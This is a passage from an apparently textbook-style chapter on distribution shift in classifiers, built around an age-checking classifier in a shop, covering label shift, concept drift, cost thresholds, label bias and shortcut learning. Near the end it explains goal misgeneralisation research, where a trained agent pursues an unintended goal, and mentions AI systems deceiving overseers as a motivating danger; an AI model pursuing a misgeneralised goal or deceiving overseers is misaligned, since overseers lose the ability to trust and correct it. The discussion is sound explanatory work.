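For example, suppose the classifier gives every photo a probability of either 0.9 or 0.1 of showing an adult, and 82% of the photos in the wine shop get 0.9. The initial guess is 50% adults. The average probability is 0.82 × 0.9 + 0.18 × 0.1 = 0.756, so the next guess is 76%. Correcting the probabilities for that proportion and averaging again gives 84%, then 87%, and the guesses settle at 90%.

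Saerens and colleagues tested the method with small neural networks trained on equal numbers from two classes. On artificial data where one class made up 10% of the new cases, the correction raised accuracy from 90.1% to 93.6%. Using the true proportions would have given 94.0%. On three sets of medical records with classes in the ratio 20 to 80, accuracy rose from 67.4% to 76.3% for diabetes, from 68.0% to 75.7% for liver disorders, and from 91.3% to 92.0% for breast cancer. They claim that corrected outputs always do better when the proportions have changed, but they found no gain on the artificial data when that class made up 40% or 60% of the new cases. When the proportions had not changed, the correction lowered accuracy by 0.1 points. They therefore advise applying it only after a statistical test has shown a significant change.

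The correction also needs probabilities that roughly match real frequencies. If a network assigns a 0.99 probability of "adult" to a set of photos but only 80% of them show adults, the corrected probabilities will also be wrong.

### Class proportions from a confusion matrix

Lipton and colleagues estimate the new proportions using only the classifier's predicted labels, so the method works even if the classifier's probabilities don't match real frequencies. Their motivating example is a pneumonia detector trained when 0.1% of patients had the disease. In January, it suddenly classifies 5% of patients as having pneumonia. The true share is probably not 5%, since the detector makes mistakes, but the clinic has no new diagnoses to check against.

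The method uses a confusion matrix, a table that gives, for each true class, how often the classifier returns each answer. Developers compute it from labelled photos that they kept out of training. Suppose the age classifier answers "adult" for 90% of adults and for 20% of minors. Under label shift each class looks the same as before, and the classifier hasn't changed, so these two rates still apply in the shop. If q is the unknown share of adults among the customers,

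share of "adult" answers = 0.9 × q + 0.2 × (1 − q)

The shop can observe the left-hand side without checking anyone's documents. If the classifier answers "adult" for 83% of new photos, then 0.83 = 0.2 + 0.7q, so q is 0.9. Simply counting the "adult" answers would have given 83% adults instead of 90%. With more than two classes, each possible answer gives one such equation, and the shop can solve them together by inverting the matrix.

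The estimated proportions can go into the odds formula. Lipton and colleagues instead retrain the classifier, weighting each training case by Q(y) / P(y) and setting any negative weight to zero.

Besides label shift, the method requires that every class in deployment also occurred in training, and that the classifier can distinguish the classes. If it labeled 60% of adults and 60% of minors as "adult", the share of "adult" labels would be 60% whatever the mix of customers. A weak classifier makes the estimate noisy. An error of one percentage point in the observed share shifts q by about 1.4 points if the classifier labels 90% of adults and 20% of minors as "adult", but by 10 points if those rates are 55% and 45%.

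Epidemiologists used a similar estimator in 1966 to compare a screening test with a reference test, though Lipton and colleagues learned of this after submitting their paper. By 2002 the confusion-matrix method was standard, and Saerens and colleagues compared it with their own, which used expectation-maximisation. When the true share was 10%, expectation-maximisation estimated 14.7% on average and the confusion matrix 18.1%, though accuracy after correction was nearly the same. Lipton and colleagues' 2018 paper adds a proof that the estimate converges to the truth as the samples grow, bounds on its error, and tests on images, which earlier methods handled poorly.

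Those tests used handwritten digits and the small CIFAR-10 images, and the team created the shift by resampling the classes, which guaranteed that the label-shift assumption held. Saerens and colleagues also chose their test cases by class. The experiments are good evidence that the corrections work when only the class proportions change, but they can't show how often that happens in practice.

The method can go badly wrong without any warning. Suppose the shop's lamp fails while the share of adults stays at 90%, and the dim photos lower the share of "adult" answers from 83% to 62%. The equation gives q = (0.62 − 0.2)/0.7 = 0.6, so the shop would conclude that 40% of its customers are minors. It would lower the threshold only to 0.4, when 0.1 suits 90% adults, and would keep turning away adults whom the right correction would have let through. Lipton and colleagues propose checking whether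 the old photos, weighted by the estimated proportions, resemble the new ones overall. Here the old photos would still be too bright to match.

A college next door would break the assumption in another way, because the shop's adults would then be mostly between 18 and 21 and would no longer look like the adults in the training photos. The method would work again if the shop used age in years as the class, because nineteen-year-olds would look the same as before and only the share of each age would have changed. But a classifier confuses neighbouring ages so often that the estimates would be very noisy, so the shop would do better to group the ages into a few bands.

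### Concept drift needs new labels

Suppose that 70% of the people with a certain heavily made-up look in the training photos were adults. Then the fashion reaches schools, and the share falls to 40% among customers with that look. The most accurate answer for these photos changes from "adult" to "not adult". Among people with a look without make-up that was 70% adult in training, the share is still 70%.

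Reweighting the old photos can't produce this change. In a made-up example, seven of ten training photos are labeled "adult" and three "not adult". A weight that depends only on the photo multiplies both groups equally, so a weight of 10 turns 7 and 3 into 70 and 30, which is still 70% adults. The larger weights would only make the classifier more confident in the outdated answer.

Weighting the labels does no better. To lower the share of adults among faces with makeup from 70% to 40%, each minor would have to count 3.5 times as much as each adult, since 7 / (7 + 3 × 3.5) is 0.4. But the same weight would also lower the share among faces without makeup to 40%, when it should still be 70%. Label weights multiply the odds for every photo by the same factor. That corrects for label shift, but not for a fashion that only some people follow, because the fashion changes the odds for only some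 of the photos.

A weight that depends on both the photo and the label could reproduce the new situation exactly, but it would have to equal Q(x, y) / P(x, y). Calculating that ratio requires the new share of adults for each kind of face. To find those shares, someone would have to check the ages of current customers, which would give the shop new labels to train on.

New photos alone don't help either. In the extreme case from *Environment and Distribution Shift*, every "cat" becomes a "dog", and nothing in the pictures shows the change. A rewritten labelling rule, such as an age limit of 21, also changes P(y | x) in a way the photos don't show, but the people who rewrote the rule know about it.

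Retraining on new labels also can't recover all the lost accuracy here. Before the fashion spread, the best answer for faces with make-up was "adult", which was right 70% of the time. The old classifier still answers "adult" and is now right 40% of the time. A classifier trained on new labels would answer "not adult" and be right 60% of the time. That is still ten points below the original accuracy, because make-up has made the two groups harder to tell apart.

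### Face verification when people put on masks

In 2020 millions of people began wearing masks, and NIST measured the effect on face verification. Masks changed the photos but not the correct answers, which depend only on whether two photos show the same person. For software trained mainly on bare faces, this is close to the case where weighting fails because the training data lacked the new inputs.

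Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka (2020), in *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 6A*, tested 89 algorithms submitted before mid-March 2020, using 6.2 million photos of a million people. Each comparison paired a good-quality photo from an application for immigration benefits with a webcam photo from a border crossing, and software drew a mask on the webcam photo. The team varied the mask's shape, its colour and how much of the nose it covered. They also ran the same photos without masks, so any difference in the results came from the masks.

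The main measure was the false non-match rate, the share of genuine pairs that an algorithm rejects. The team set each algorithm's threshold to accept no more than one impostor in 100,000. The best algorithms rejected about 0.3% of genuine pairs without masks and about 5% with the largest masks, which hid around 70% of the face. Other algorithms with error rates below 1% without masks failed on 20% to 50% of the masked photos, so accuracy on bare faces was a poor guide to accuracy on masked ones. For the median algorithm, errors rose by a factor of 10 when the mask left the nose free, 25 when it covered the nose in the usual way, and 36 when it reached almost to the eyes.

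Four months later, *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 6B* (Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka, 2020) added 65 algorithms submitted since mid-March. NIST had told developers about the mask tests beforehand and invited software that could handle masks.

| | Submitted before mid-March 2020 | Submitted later |
|---|---|---|
| Best algorithms, no mask | about 0.3% | 0.3% to 0.5% |
| Best algorithms, masked | about 5% | 2.4% to 5% |
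| Weaker algorithms that did well without masks, masked | 20% to 50% | 10% to 40% |
| Rise in median error, nose free / usual / near the eyes | 10 / 25 / 36 times | 6 / 20 / 30 times |

The median error on masked faces was about 25% lower among the later algorithms, and some developers cut theirs to as little as a tenth of its earlier level. Every later algorithm was still less accurate on masked faces than on unmasked ones. The team estimated that the best algorithms were now about as accurate on masked faces as the best had been on unmasked faces in mid-2017.

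NIST trains no algorithms itself, and it did not know which of the later ones had been designed with masks in mind, so its results can't show how much of the gain came from retraining. A developer may have trained an old network further on masked faces, built a new one, or added a mask detector and switched to comparing only the area around the eyes, an approach that Ngan and colleagues outline. Some of the gain may be progress that would have happened without the pandemic. The two groups also contain different developers, so the drop in the median is weaker evidence than the tenfold improvements, which compare algorithms from the same company.

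The later algorithms made fewer errors on the same kind of masked photos, so the uncovered part of the face held useful information that the earlier algorithms had missed. We can't tell from these results how much of the remaining gap between 0.3% and 2.4% is unavoidable because the mouth and nose are hidden.

Adapting to one new kind of input also didn't guarantee success on another. When both photos in a pair showed masks, most algorithms accepted impostors 10 to 100 times as often at the same threshold. At least two, from Idemia and Pensees, accepted impostors at a roughly constant rate across all combinations of masked and unmasked photos.

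Developers could use NIST's method of drawing masks to get labelled examples of masked faces without collecting new photos. They would draw masks on their existing training photos and keep the recorded identities, which are still correct. A shop with a broken lamp could likewise darken its old training photos and keep the dates of birth. The result depends on how closely the edited photos resemble real ones. NIST's masks were all one plain colour and fitted to each face, whereas real masks can be patterned or slip out of place, and a dark one can make the camera overexpose the skin around the eyes.

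## What counts as a changed objective

An objective changes only when the people responsible for the classifier decide they want something different from it. When minors took up make-up that made them look older, the best answer for some faces changed, but the objective stayed the same. The people responsible may decide that one kind of mistake matters more than they used to think, that the line between the labels belongs elsewhere, or that they need to predict something else. Some of these decisions create much more work than others.

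| What people change | In the example | Cheapest correct response |
|---|---|---|
| The costs of errors | Accepting a minor now counts as nine times as bad as rejecting an adult | Move the threshold |
| The labelling rule | The age limit is 16 instead of 18 | Work out new labels from the dates of birth and retrain, or move the cut-off of a model that estimates age |
| The quantity to predict | The shop wants to know whom the alcohol is for | Find a new gold standard, collect labels from it and retrain |

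### New costs for the same two mistakes

Suppose the shop has always scored its classifier by accuracy, but the council now threatens to withdraw the licence of any shop that sells alcohol to minors. The manager decides that accepting a minor is nine times as bad as rejecting an adult. Every photo keeps its correct label. Only the measure of success changes, from the share of right answers to a total of the wrong ones, weighted by how bad each one is.

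Write c_FA for the cost of accepting a minor (a false acceptance) and c_FR for the cost of rejecting an adult (a false rejection). If a photo has probability p of showing an adult, accepting the customer has an expected cost of (1 − p) × c_FA, and rejecting the customer has an expected cost of p × c_FR. Accepting is at least as good when

(1 − p) × c_FA ≤ p × c_FR

c_FA ≤ p × (c_FA + c_FR)

p ≥ c_FA / (c_FA + c_FR)

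If accepting a minor costs the same as rejecting an adult, the shop should accept customers whose probability of being an adult is above 0.5. If accepting a minor costs 9 times as much, the threshold rises to 0.9. Suppose 100 customers each get a probability of 0.8 from their photos. With the 9 to 1 ratio, accepting them all lets through 20 minors at a cost of 180, while rejecting them all turns away 80 adults at a cost of 80, so the shop should reject them even though each is probably an adult. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) makes the same point about a bank that refuses a large card payment even though it is most likely legitimate.

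In the earlier example of five invented photos, raising the threshold lowers both accuracy and cost. With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier accepts the 17-year-old and gets the other four right, for an accuracy of 80% and a cost of 9. With a threshold of 0.9, it correctly rejects the 17-year-old but wrongly rejects the 24-year-old and the 18-year-old, so accuracy drops to 60% and the cost drops to 2. If the staff kept reporting accuracy, they would record a steep decline even though the classifier had become more useful to them.

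Each of the two costs must be the difference between what the wrong decision and the right decision would cost for the same customer. Elkan criticises a published loan dataset in which refusing a bad borrower costs 0 and refusing a good one costs 1, because the bank has the same cash after refusing either borrower. In the shop, suppose that every rejection costs 1 because staff have to check a document, and that an illegal sale costs 10. Then c_FA is 10 − 1 = 9, because rejecting the minor would have cost 1, and c_FR is 1.

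Costs can also vary from case to case. In Elkan's card example, the bank gains $20 by refusing a fraudulent payment and loses $20 by refusing a legitimate one. If it approves a fraudulent payment, it loses the whole amount, and if it approves a legitimate one, it earns 2% of the payment. The bank should therefore approve a $100 payment if the probability of fraud is below about 15%, but a $10,000 payment only if it is below about 2%. Similarly, a shop could use the same network for beer and spirits but set a higher threshold for spirits.

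None of this requires retraining if the probabilities are well calibrated, meaning that 90% of the photos given a probability of 0.9 do show adults. If only 80% do, accepting those customers costs an average of 1.8 each and rejecting them costs 0.8, so the 0.9 threshold accepts customers the shop should reject. Even then, the shop can often keep the network. The staff can look up dates of birth for a sample of recent photos and choose the threshold with the lowest total cost on that sample. Elkan recommends this for naive Bayes, a simple classifier whose probabilities tend to be too extreme but which usually ranks cases in the right order. The software library scikit-learn includes a tool that tunes the threshold this way, and its documentation demonstrates it on Elkan's loan problem.

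A developer could instead retrain the network with every minor counted nine times and keep the threshold at 0.5. Elkan proves that this is equivalent in principle to changing the threshold. He advises against it because changing the balance of the classes has little effect on what the methods he examined (Bayesian classifiers and decision trees) learn. He recommends training on the data as they are and applying the costs to the resulting probabilities.

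Dmochowski, Sajda and Parra (2010), in *Maximum Likelihood in Cost-Sensitive Learning*, show when moving the threshold is not enough. If the model can represent the true probabilities and has enough data, moving the threshold is optimal for every ratio of costs. If it can't represent them, the best weights depend on the costs. In their example, a classifier can only separate two overlapping clouds of points with a straight line. Moving the threshold shifts the line without turning it, but the best line when one kind of mistake has a very high cost is at right angles to the best line when the other kind does. For models like this, they prefer to retrain with each case weighted by its cost. As with a changed mix of photos, a small, crude model may therefore need new weights, while a large network trained on plenty of photos probably needs only a new threshold. This is an inference from the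 theory, since neither paper tested modern networks.

Dmochowski and colleagues also point out that costs and class proportions affect the risk only through their product. Making errors on minors nine times as costly therefore changes the best threshold just as much as making minors nine times as common relative to adults. In the wine shop with 90% adults, the most accurate threshold on the network's original probability was 0.1. If that shop adopts the 9-to-1 costs, the two corrections cancel and the threshold returns to 0.5. Anyone who later adjusts the threshold for a new clientele needs to know that it already accounts for the costs.

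### The age limit moves from 18 to 16

Australia's ban on social media accounts for children under 16 took effect on 10 December 2025. If the company behind the shop's classifier wanted to sell it to a social media platform there, the labelling rule would become "16 or over on the day of the photo". The correct answer would change only for people who were 16 or 17 on that day.

If the company kept the dates of birth, it can work out the new labels for all its old photos and retrain on them without collecting new images. If it kept only the labels "adult" and "not adult", it can't separate the 16-year-olds from the 12-year-olds, and it has to go back to the documents. This is a good reason to store the gold standard as well as the labels derived from it.

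The test photos also need new labels. Under the new limit, the classifier should accept the 17-year-old in one of the five photos, so its old answers, at the old threshold of 0.5, now score 100% instead of 80%. The two scores are for different tasks, so the increase is not an improvement.

Keeping the old network and accepting anyone with, say, a 10% probability of being 18 or over works badly, because that probability doesn't determine the probability of being 16 or over. For example, the old network might give a probability of 0.1 to every photo in two groups of 100 people. The first group has clear photos of older teenagers: 10 people are 18 or over, 80 are 16 or 17, and 10 are younger. The second has blurred photos: 10 people are 18 or over, 10 are 16 or 17, and 80 are younger. Under the new limit of 16, 90% of the first group should get in but only 20% of the second, and any threshold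 on the old probability accepts either both groups or neither.

A model that estimates age in years doesn't need retraining just because the company changes the cut-off from 18 to 16, since its output was never tied to one limit. The company still has to measure the errors around the new limit and choose a new safety margin. *Early Lessons from Australia's Teen Social Media Ban* (Jahangir and Scott, 2026) reports that platforms used facial age estimation despite its known inaccuracy near 16. A photo collection made for alcohol sales may also contain few 14- and 15-year-olds, whose ages matter under the new rule. The company would then need new photos, because relabelling the old ones can't fill that gap.

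The same reasoning applies to inputs other than faces. Meta, which runs Facebook and Instagram, uses AI to search profiles for clues to age, such as birthday celebrations and mentions of school grades (Meta, 2026). Greetings on someone's seventeenth birthday are evidence for the label "not adult" if the age limit is 18, but for "old enough" if the limit is 16.

Meta had removed more than 750,000 accounts by the end of June 2026. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, said that more than eight in ten teenagers were still using social media three months after the ban began (The News International, *Most Australian teens still active on social media despite ban*, 2026). These results are weak evidence about age classifiers because about half of the children who kept their accounts said the platform had never checked their age, according to *Αυστραλία*, a Greek article on the same survey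 from enikos.gr. Others said that a check had judged them older than they were.

How platforms used the checks also mattered. Jahangir and Scott describe platforms inviting users who had already declared that they were under 16 to "correct" their age with a further check, which let some of them regain access. Suppose 950 of 1,000 such users really are under 16 and the check wrongly passes one child in ten. It would readmit 95 children and at most 50 older users. Even if the cut-off is exactly right, the result can be poor because almost everyone who takes the check is a child.

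### When health cost stood in for health need

Suppose the shop learns that adults buy most of the alcohol local teenagers drink, and it wants to know whether a purchase is for a minor. That can't be determined from the buyer's date of birth or from any threshold on the buyer's probability of being an adult. The shop would need a new gold standard, perhaps interviews about a sample of purchases, and it might find that the buyer's face gives hardly any information about whom the alcohol is for. *Environment and Distribution Shift* has a similar case, in which a classifier built to tell cats from dogs must now tell white animals from black ones. The textbook's advice is to collect new labels and train from scratch.

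The best-documented real case comes from American health care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines a commercial algorithm that selects patients for programmes offering extra care to people with complex needs. The algorithm used a patient's insurance claims from one year, but not their race, to predict the cost of their care in the next. The developers used cost as a stand-in for need. At the hospital in the study, patients above the 97th percentile of predicted cost automatically qualified for the programme, and doctors considered those between the 55th and 97th percentiles.

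The data covered 6,079 patients who described themselves as Black and 43,539 who described themselves as white. At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Black patients were therefore sicker on average than white patients with the same score. Blood tests and blood pressure readings showed the same pattern, so the difference doesn't depend on how doctors record diagnoses.

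The algorithm did well at its stated objective, which was to predict costs. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 a year and white patients $4,995. But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, which Obermeyer and colleagues attribute to barriers such as poverty and distrust of the health system. They write that "accurate prediction of costs necessarily means being racially biased on health," so more data would have made the cost predictions more exact without removing the bias.

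Changing the threshold would not have helped much either, because it leaves the order of patients unchanged. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* explains that these programmes have limited places, so the score has to put the neediest patients first.

Obermeyer and colleagues then changed the label. They trained three new models in the same way on two thirds of the data and tested them on the remaining third. One model predicted total cost, another predicted avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted the number of active chronic conditions. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total cost, and 26.7% when it predicted chronic conditions. The group chosen by chronic conditions accounted for 12.1% of all costs, against 16.5% for the group chosen by total cost, but that is a drawback only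 if the goal is to find expensive patients.

The paper's abstract reports a larger increase, from 17.7% to 46.5%. It comes from a simulation that replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the margin. The simulation used illnesses recorded in the year the algorithm was predicting, which would not be available in advance. The rise from 14.1% to 26.7% is therefore the better guide to the possible effect of a new label.

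Doctors, who could overrule the scores, corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who entered the programme, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random from those with similar scores. Chance could easily explain the difference.

The health systems' purpose had always been to find people in need. The experiment changed the quantity that the model predicted, and so changed the objective in the sense of a labelling rule and a measure. The change took fairly little work because the same patients' medical records already contained the new labels. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes a method for comparing possible labels before training a full model, and reports that a sample of 1,024 patients was enough to pick the least biased of these three. However, the method can only compare labels that somebody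 has thought of and recorded, and a count of chronic conditions is itself a stand-in for need.

### A rewritten rule can look like a changed world

In each of these cases, somebody knew that the objective had changed. Often, though, the people who maintain a classifier notice only that it disagrees with recent labels more than it did with older ones. Either the world or the labelling rule may have changed, and either would appear as a change in P(y | x).

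Some writers use one name for both kinds of change. DataEval's *Distribution Shift*, a guide to a software package for checking data, uses "concept drift" for both a new type of vehicle that resembles an existing class and "changes in labeling standards". *Environment and Distribution Shift* uses the similar term "concept shift" only for changes in the definitions of labels, such as job titles and the diagnostic criteria for mental illness. The shared name correctly describes the probabilities, but it hides a difference that matters for the old data.

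The age example shows what the shared name hides. Let a be a person's age, and let r(a) be 1 if the rule accepts people of that age and 0 if it doesn't. Then the probability that a photo has the label "accept" is

P(accept | x) = Σ_a P(a | x) × r(a)

The factor P(a | x) describes the world, namely how old the people with such a face are. The factor r(a) is the rule. Photos and labels reveal only the sum. Here are invented figures for 1,000 people with one particular look:

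| | Before | The limit drops to 16 | The limit stays at 18 and people with this look are older |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 16 | 400 | 400 | 200 |
| 16 or 17 | 300 | 300 | 200 |
| 18 or over | 300 | 300 | 600 |
| Labelled "accept" | 300 | 600 | 600 |

A file containing only photos and labels looks the same in the last two columns, with 600 of 1,000 people labelled "accept". Any statistical test gives the same result on identical files, so a better test or a larger sample can't distinguish the two explanations.

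The pattern of labels across many faces makes one explanation more plausible, but it can't rule out the other. A lower limit raises the share of "accept" labels wherever there are 16- and 17-year-olds, while a fashion for make-up affects only the people who follow it. But if all customers were two years older than before and also looked two years younger for their age, the photos would be the same as before, and a limit of 18 would produce exactly the labels that a limit of 16 used to produce. Nobody would believe this had happened, but that is because of what we know about people, which isn't in the file. Kusner and Loftus (2020) point out in *The long road to fairer algorithms* that many causal models can produce the same data set, so researchers also need experiments and expert knowledge to choose between them.

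If a record of how the labels were made lists which age limit was in force on which date, then the missing factor r(a) is known, and any remaining change must come from the world. If the record also contains the dates of birth, the staff can apply the old limit to the new customers and check whether the share returns to its old value.

Whether the rule or the world has changed determines how useful the old photos are. Old photos are as useful as ever after a change of rule, once they have new labels. Relabelling doesn't help after a change in the world, because the labels are still correct for the people in the photos, but the network would learn an outdated relation between faces and ages from them. The worst course is to pool old and new photos without checking which kind of change occurred. If the age limit dropped to 16 and the developers combine 1,000 old photos of people with the same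 look, 300 of them labelled "accept", with 1,000 new ones, 600 of them labelled "accept", the network learns a probability of 0.45 for that look. The right figure was 0.3 under the old rule and is 0.6 under the new one.

Records work well for age because the rule is short and anyone can apply it, but medical diagnoses are harder. According to *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine*, recorded diagnoses may reflect clinicians' judgement, local circumstances and limited resources instead of standard criteria, so two populations can differ in their diagnoses without differing in disease. The rule clinicians actually follow can therefore change while the official criteria stay the same, and a record of those criteria would not show the change. To detect it, a hospital needs evidence that doesn't depend on the same judgement, such as blood tests or a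 sample of old and new cases that one group of doctors diagnoses again.

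## When the training data fit more than one rule

A classifier can start to disagree with its labels even though neither the labelling rule nor the way people look at a given age has changed. The network may have learned a different rule from the one its developers intended, but one that gave nearly the same answers on the training photos. Nobody notices the difference until the classifier is used on photos where the two rules give different answers.

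Suppose the developers took 5,000 photos of adults from an identity-card scanner and 5,000 photos of minors from parents' phones. Every scan shows the card's faint print pattern. A network could learn the intended rule, judging age from the face, and be right for, say, 95% of people. It could also answer "adult" when the print pattern is present and "minor" otherwise, which is right for all 10,000 photos. The pattern is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not part of the labelling rule. Using the shortcut gives a lower average loss, so the network will probably learn it, and testing on photos held out from the same collection won't reveal the problem.

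The shop then puts the classifier on its website, where customers may upload either a card scan or a phone photo. These are the results for 1,000 invented customers:

| Customers | Number | Right by the print pattern | Right by the face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults, card scan | 300 | 300 | 285 |
| Adults, phone photo | 600 | 0 | 570 |
| Minors, phone photo | 80 | 80 | 76 |
| Minors, card scan | 20 | 0 | 19 |
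| All | 1,000 | 380 | 950 |

Accuracy falls from 100% in testing to 38%. The labelling rule is the same as before, and the dates of birth confirm every label. From the files alone, though, it looks as if someone had rewritten the rule, because none of the phone photos in training were labelled "adult" and now 600 out of 680 are. Of the four things people call the objective, only the learned rule differed from the rest, and it had differed since training ended.

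More photos from the same two sources wouldn't help, because the shortcut would also classify those correctly. Reweighting the old photos wouldn't help either, because they include no phone photos of adults and no scanned photos of minors.

### Networks with equal test scores

In this example the shortcut does better on the training photos than the intended rule. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call such cases structural failures. One of their examples is a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious spots. The doctors may have known things the photos didn't show, so a classifier that ignored the ink might have scored worse.

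Their main subject is a different situation, underspecification. A training procedure is underspecified if it could return many different classifiers with about the same risk on the training population. These classifiers get similar test scores, so chance factors such as the random starting weights determine which one the developers get.

A standard epidemic model shows how this happens. Early on, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. The growth rate is 0.2 per day if β is 0.3 and D is 10, and also if β is 0.7 and D is 2. Both pairs fit case numbers from the first weeks equally well, but at the peak about 30% of the population is ill with the 10-day infection and about 5% with the 2-day one.

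D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of a standard image classifier on ImageNet, changing only the random seed. Accuracy averaged 75.9% on ordinary test photos, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, and 19.7% on heavily pixelated versions, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary photos was a poor predictor of its accuracy on the pixelated ones. Two copies typically disagreed on about 25% of ordinary photos and on 51% of photos that showed the same kinds of object in varied settings.

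One of their medical cases is closer to the shop's change of cameras. The team trained ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease in photos of the retina, again with different random starts, using photos from four types of camera. On photos from a fifth type, the copies' scores varied more than on the standard test set, and by more than the small number of photos (287) would explain. Two copies gave about equally reliable probabilities on the first four types, but their reliability differed markedly on the fifth.

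Identically trained copies of a network should fail in the same way if the training data lead every network to one shortcut, and in different ways if the data leave the choice of rule open. The network that learned the card's print pattern is an example of the first case, so a developer who trained ten copies and found that they agreed would have no reason to feel reassured.

Those experiments date from 2020, but later work gives similar grounds for caution. Models with higher ordinary scores usually also do better on changed data, as they did on the rebuilt ImageNet. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (2025) finds that this pattern often comes from pooling unlike cases. It picks out coherent subsets of the changed data where the pattern doesn't hold, which weakens the common conclusion that harmful shortcuts are rare. A good average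 on the shop's new photos could likewise hide total failure on scanned minors, who make up only 2% of customers. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) offers a proof that the stochastic gradient method prioritizes a shortcut in one simple artificial problem, but the proof doesn't show how often this happens in large networks.

### Smiling faces marked "SAD"

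The company Aligned AI built a benchmark, HappyFaces, in which the training pictures don't show which rule is intended. Each picture shows a smiling or unsmiling face with the word "HAPPY" or "SAD" written on it. In the labelled set, every smiling face is marked "HAPPY" and every unsmiling face is marked "SAD", so a classifier can fit the labels perfectly by reading either the expression or the word. Either rule could be the intended one, since some people need to detect emotions and others need to read text. The labelled set therefore doesn't determine the right label for a smiling face marked "SAD".

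The method under test also gets unlabelled pictures, which include all four combinations of expression and word. It has to return two classifiers, one for each rule, without being told which features to look for. The unlabelled pictures show that the expression and the word don't always match, and in which pictures they conflict, but they can't show which rule is right. A person can decide that by labelling a single conflicting picture.

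The task gets harder as conflicting pictures become rarer. Aligned AI calls their share of the unlabelled set the mix rate. It scored methods on the lowest mix rate at which both classifiers get more than 90% of test pictures right, and on average performance over mix rates from 0 to 30%. According to figures the company published with the benchmark, its own method reached 92.5% at a mix rate of 10% and averaged 0.903 over the full range, where 1 would be perfect. A method that found only the text rule and returned it twice would average 75%, because it would get all the words and half the expressions right.

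It compared its method with the one in *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022), which trains a single network with two output layers, called heads. Both heads must fit the labelled pictures. On the unlabelled ones, the loss penalises mutual information, a measure of how much one head's answers reveal about the other's. Rewarding disagreement would not be enough, because a head that always gives the opposite answer still relies on the same feature. The developers then label the few pictures on which the heads differ most and keep the head that gets more of them right.

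This method tends to work best when about half the unlabelled pictures are conflicting, because expression and word are then statistically independent. At a mix rate of 10%, the two correct rules agree on 90% of the pictures, so the penalty on dependence between the heads pushes them away from those rules.

Lee and colleagues also used Waterbirds, a set of artificial pictures that place water birds and land birds on water or land backgrounds. They kept only labelled training pictures in which each bird had its usual background. On the worst of the four combinations of bird and background, their method reached 82.4% accuracy, compared with 34.8% for a pair of ordinary networks. With four labelled pictures from the new population, their method did better than two simpler forms of retraining did with 128. But it also used unlabelled pictures of the unusual combinations, which the simpler forms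 did not, so the result shows that it needed fewer labels but not necessarily fewer pictures.

*Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* reports that the best learning algorithm for this approach depends on the unlabelled data, that using the second-best can lower accuracy by up to 20 percentage points, and that producing more candidate rules doesn't solve the problem. HappyFaces is simpler than most real collections because it has only two obvious candidate features. Card scans might differ from phone photos in background, lighting and pose as well as in print pattern, and each of those differences is another possible basis for a rule.

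The company's researchers treat the benchmark as a small case of concept extrapolation, which means safely extending a concept defined in one context to a more general one (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023, *Concept Extrapolation*). Some of them have continued the work, most recently in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025). With any method of this kind, the developers still need the final label, because both rules fit everything they had labelled before.

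### Whether such a classifier has a goal

AI safety researchers call some failures of this sort goal misgeneralisation. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, say it occurs when a model in a new setting is capable of the intended task but its behaviour is consistent only with a different goal. A model is capable of a task in some setting if developers can tune it to do the task well there more quickly than they could train a model from scratch. Its behaviour is consistent with a goal if it already does the corresponding task well without tuning.

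One example from Shah and colleagues is CoinRun, a video game in which a program controls a character and gets a reward for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved it to the middle, the character usually ignored it and ran to the end. The reward was correct throughout, which distinguishes this failure from a badly chosen objective. Varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level during training was enough to make the character go after it wherever it was.

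The definition can also cover the shop's classifier. It applies to any learned function from inputs to outputs, including labels, and doesn't require the model to represent a goal internally or have a "desire" to pursue it. Shah and colleagues include image classifiers among their examples. In one, a network that was supposed to tell wolves from huskies detected snow instead, because all the wolves in its training pictures had snow around them. The shop's classifier is similarly very good at detecting card scans, a task nobody gave it. The word "goal" here distinguishes a network that gives haphazard answers on new photos from one that reliably detects the wrong thing. A 15-year-old who learns that card scans get through can exploit the second network every time.

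But the word has a stricter sense in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Langosco, Koch and colleagues, which describes a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that is capable and goal-directed and still fails. A classifier chooses no actions, and one with frozen weights pursues no goal, as the example of the miswired till showed. If good performance were enough to attribute a goal, we could attribute one to any network, since every network is perfect at the task of giving the answers it gives. Shah and colleagues require a "non-trivial task", but people can still disagree about which tasks count. The dangers that make the subject important to them, such as a system deceiving its overseers to achieve its goal, don't arise with an age classifier.

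Both sides agree about what the network does, so the dispute is mostly about the word "goal". The shop's classifier can meet the 2022 definition, but saying it "has a goal" adds nothing to saying it learned a different rule, and wrongly suggests that it is working towards something. The capability condition is more useful because developers can test it. If they can quickly tune the card-scan detector to judge faces, they may be able to keep most of the network.

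### Retraining only the last layer

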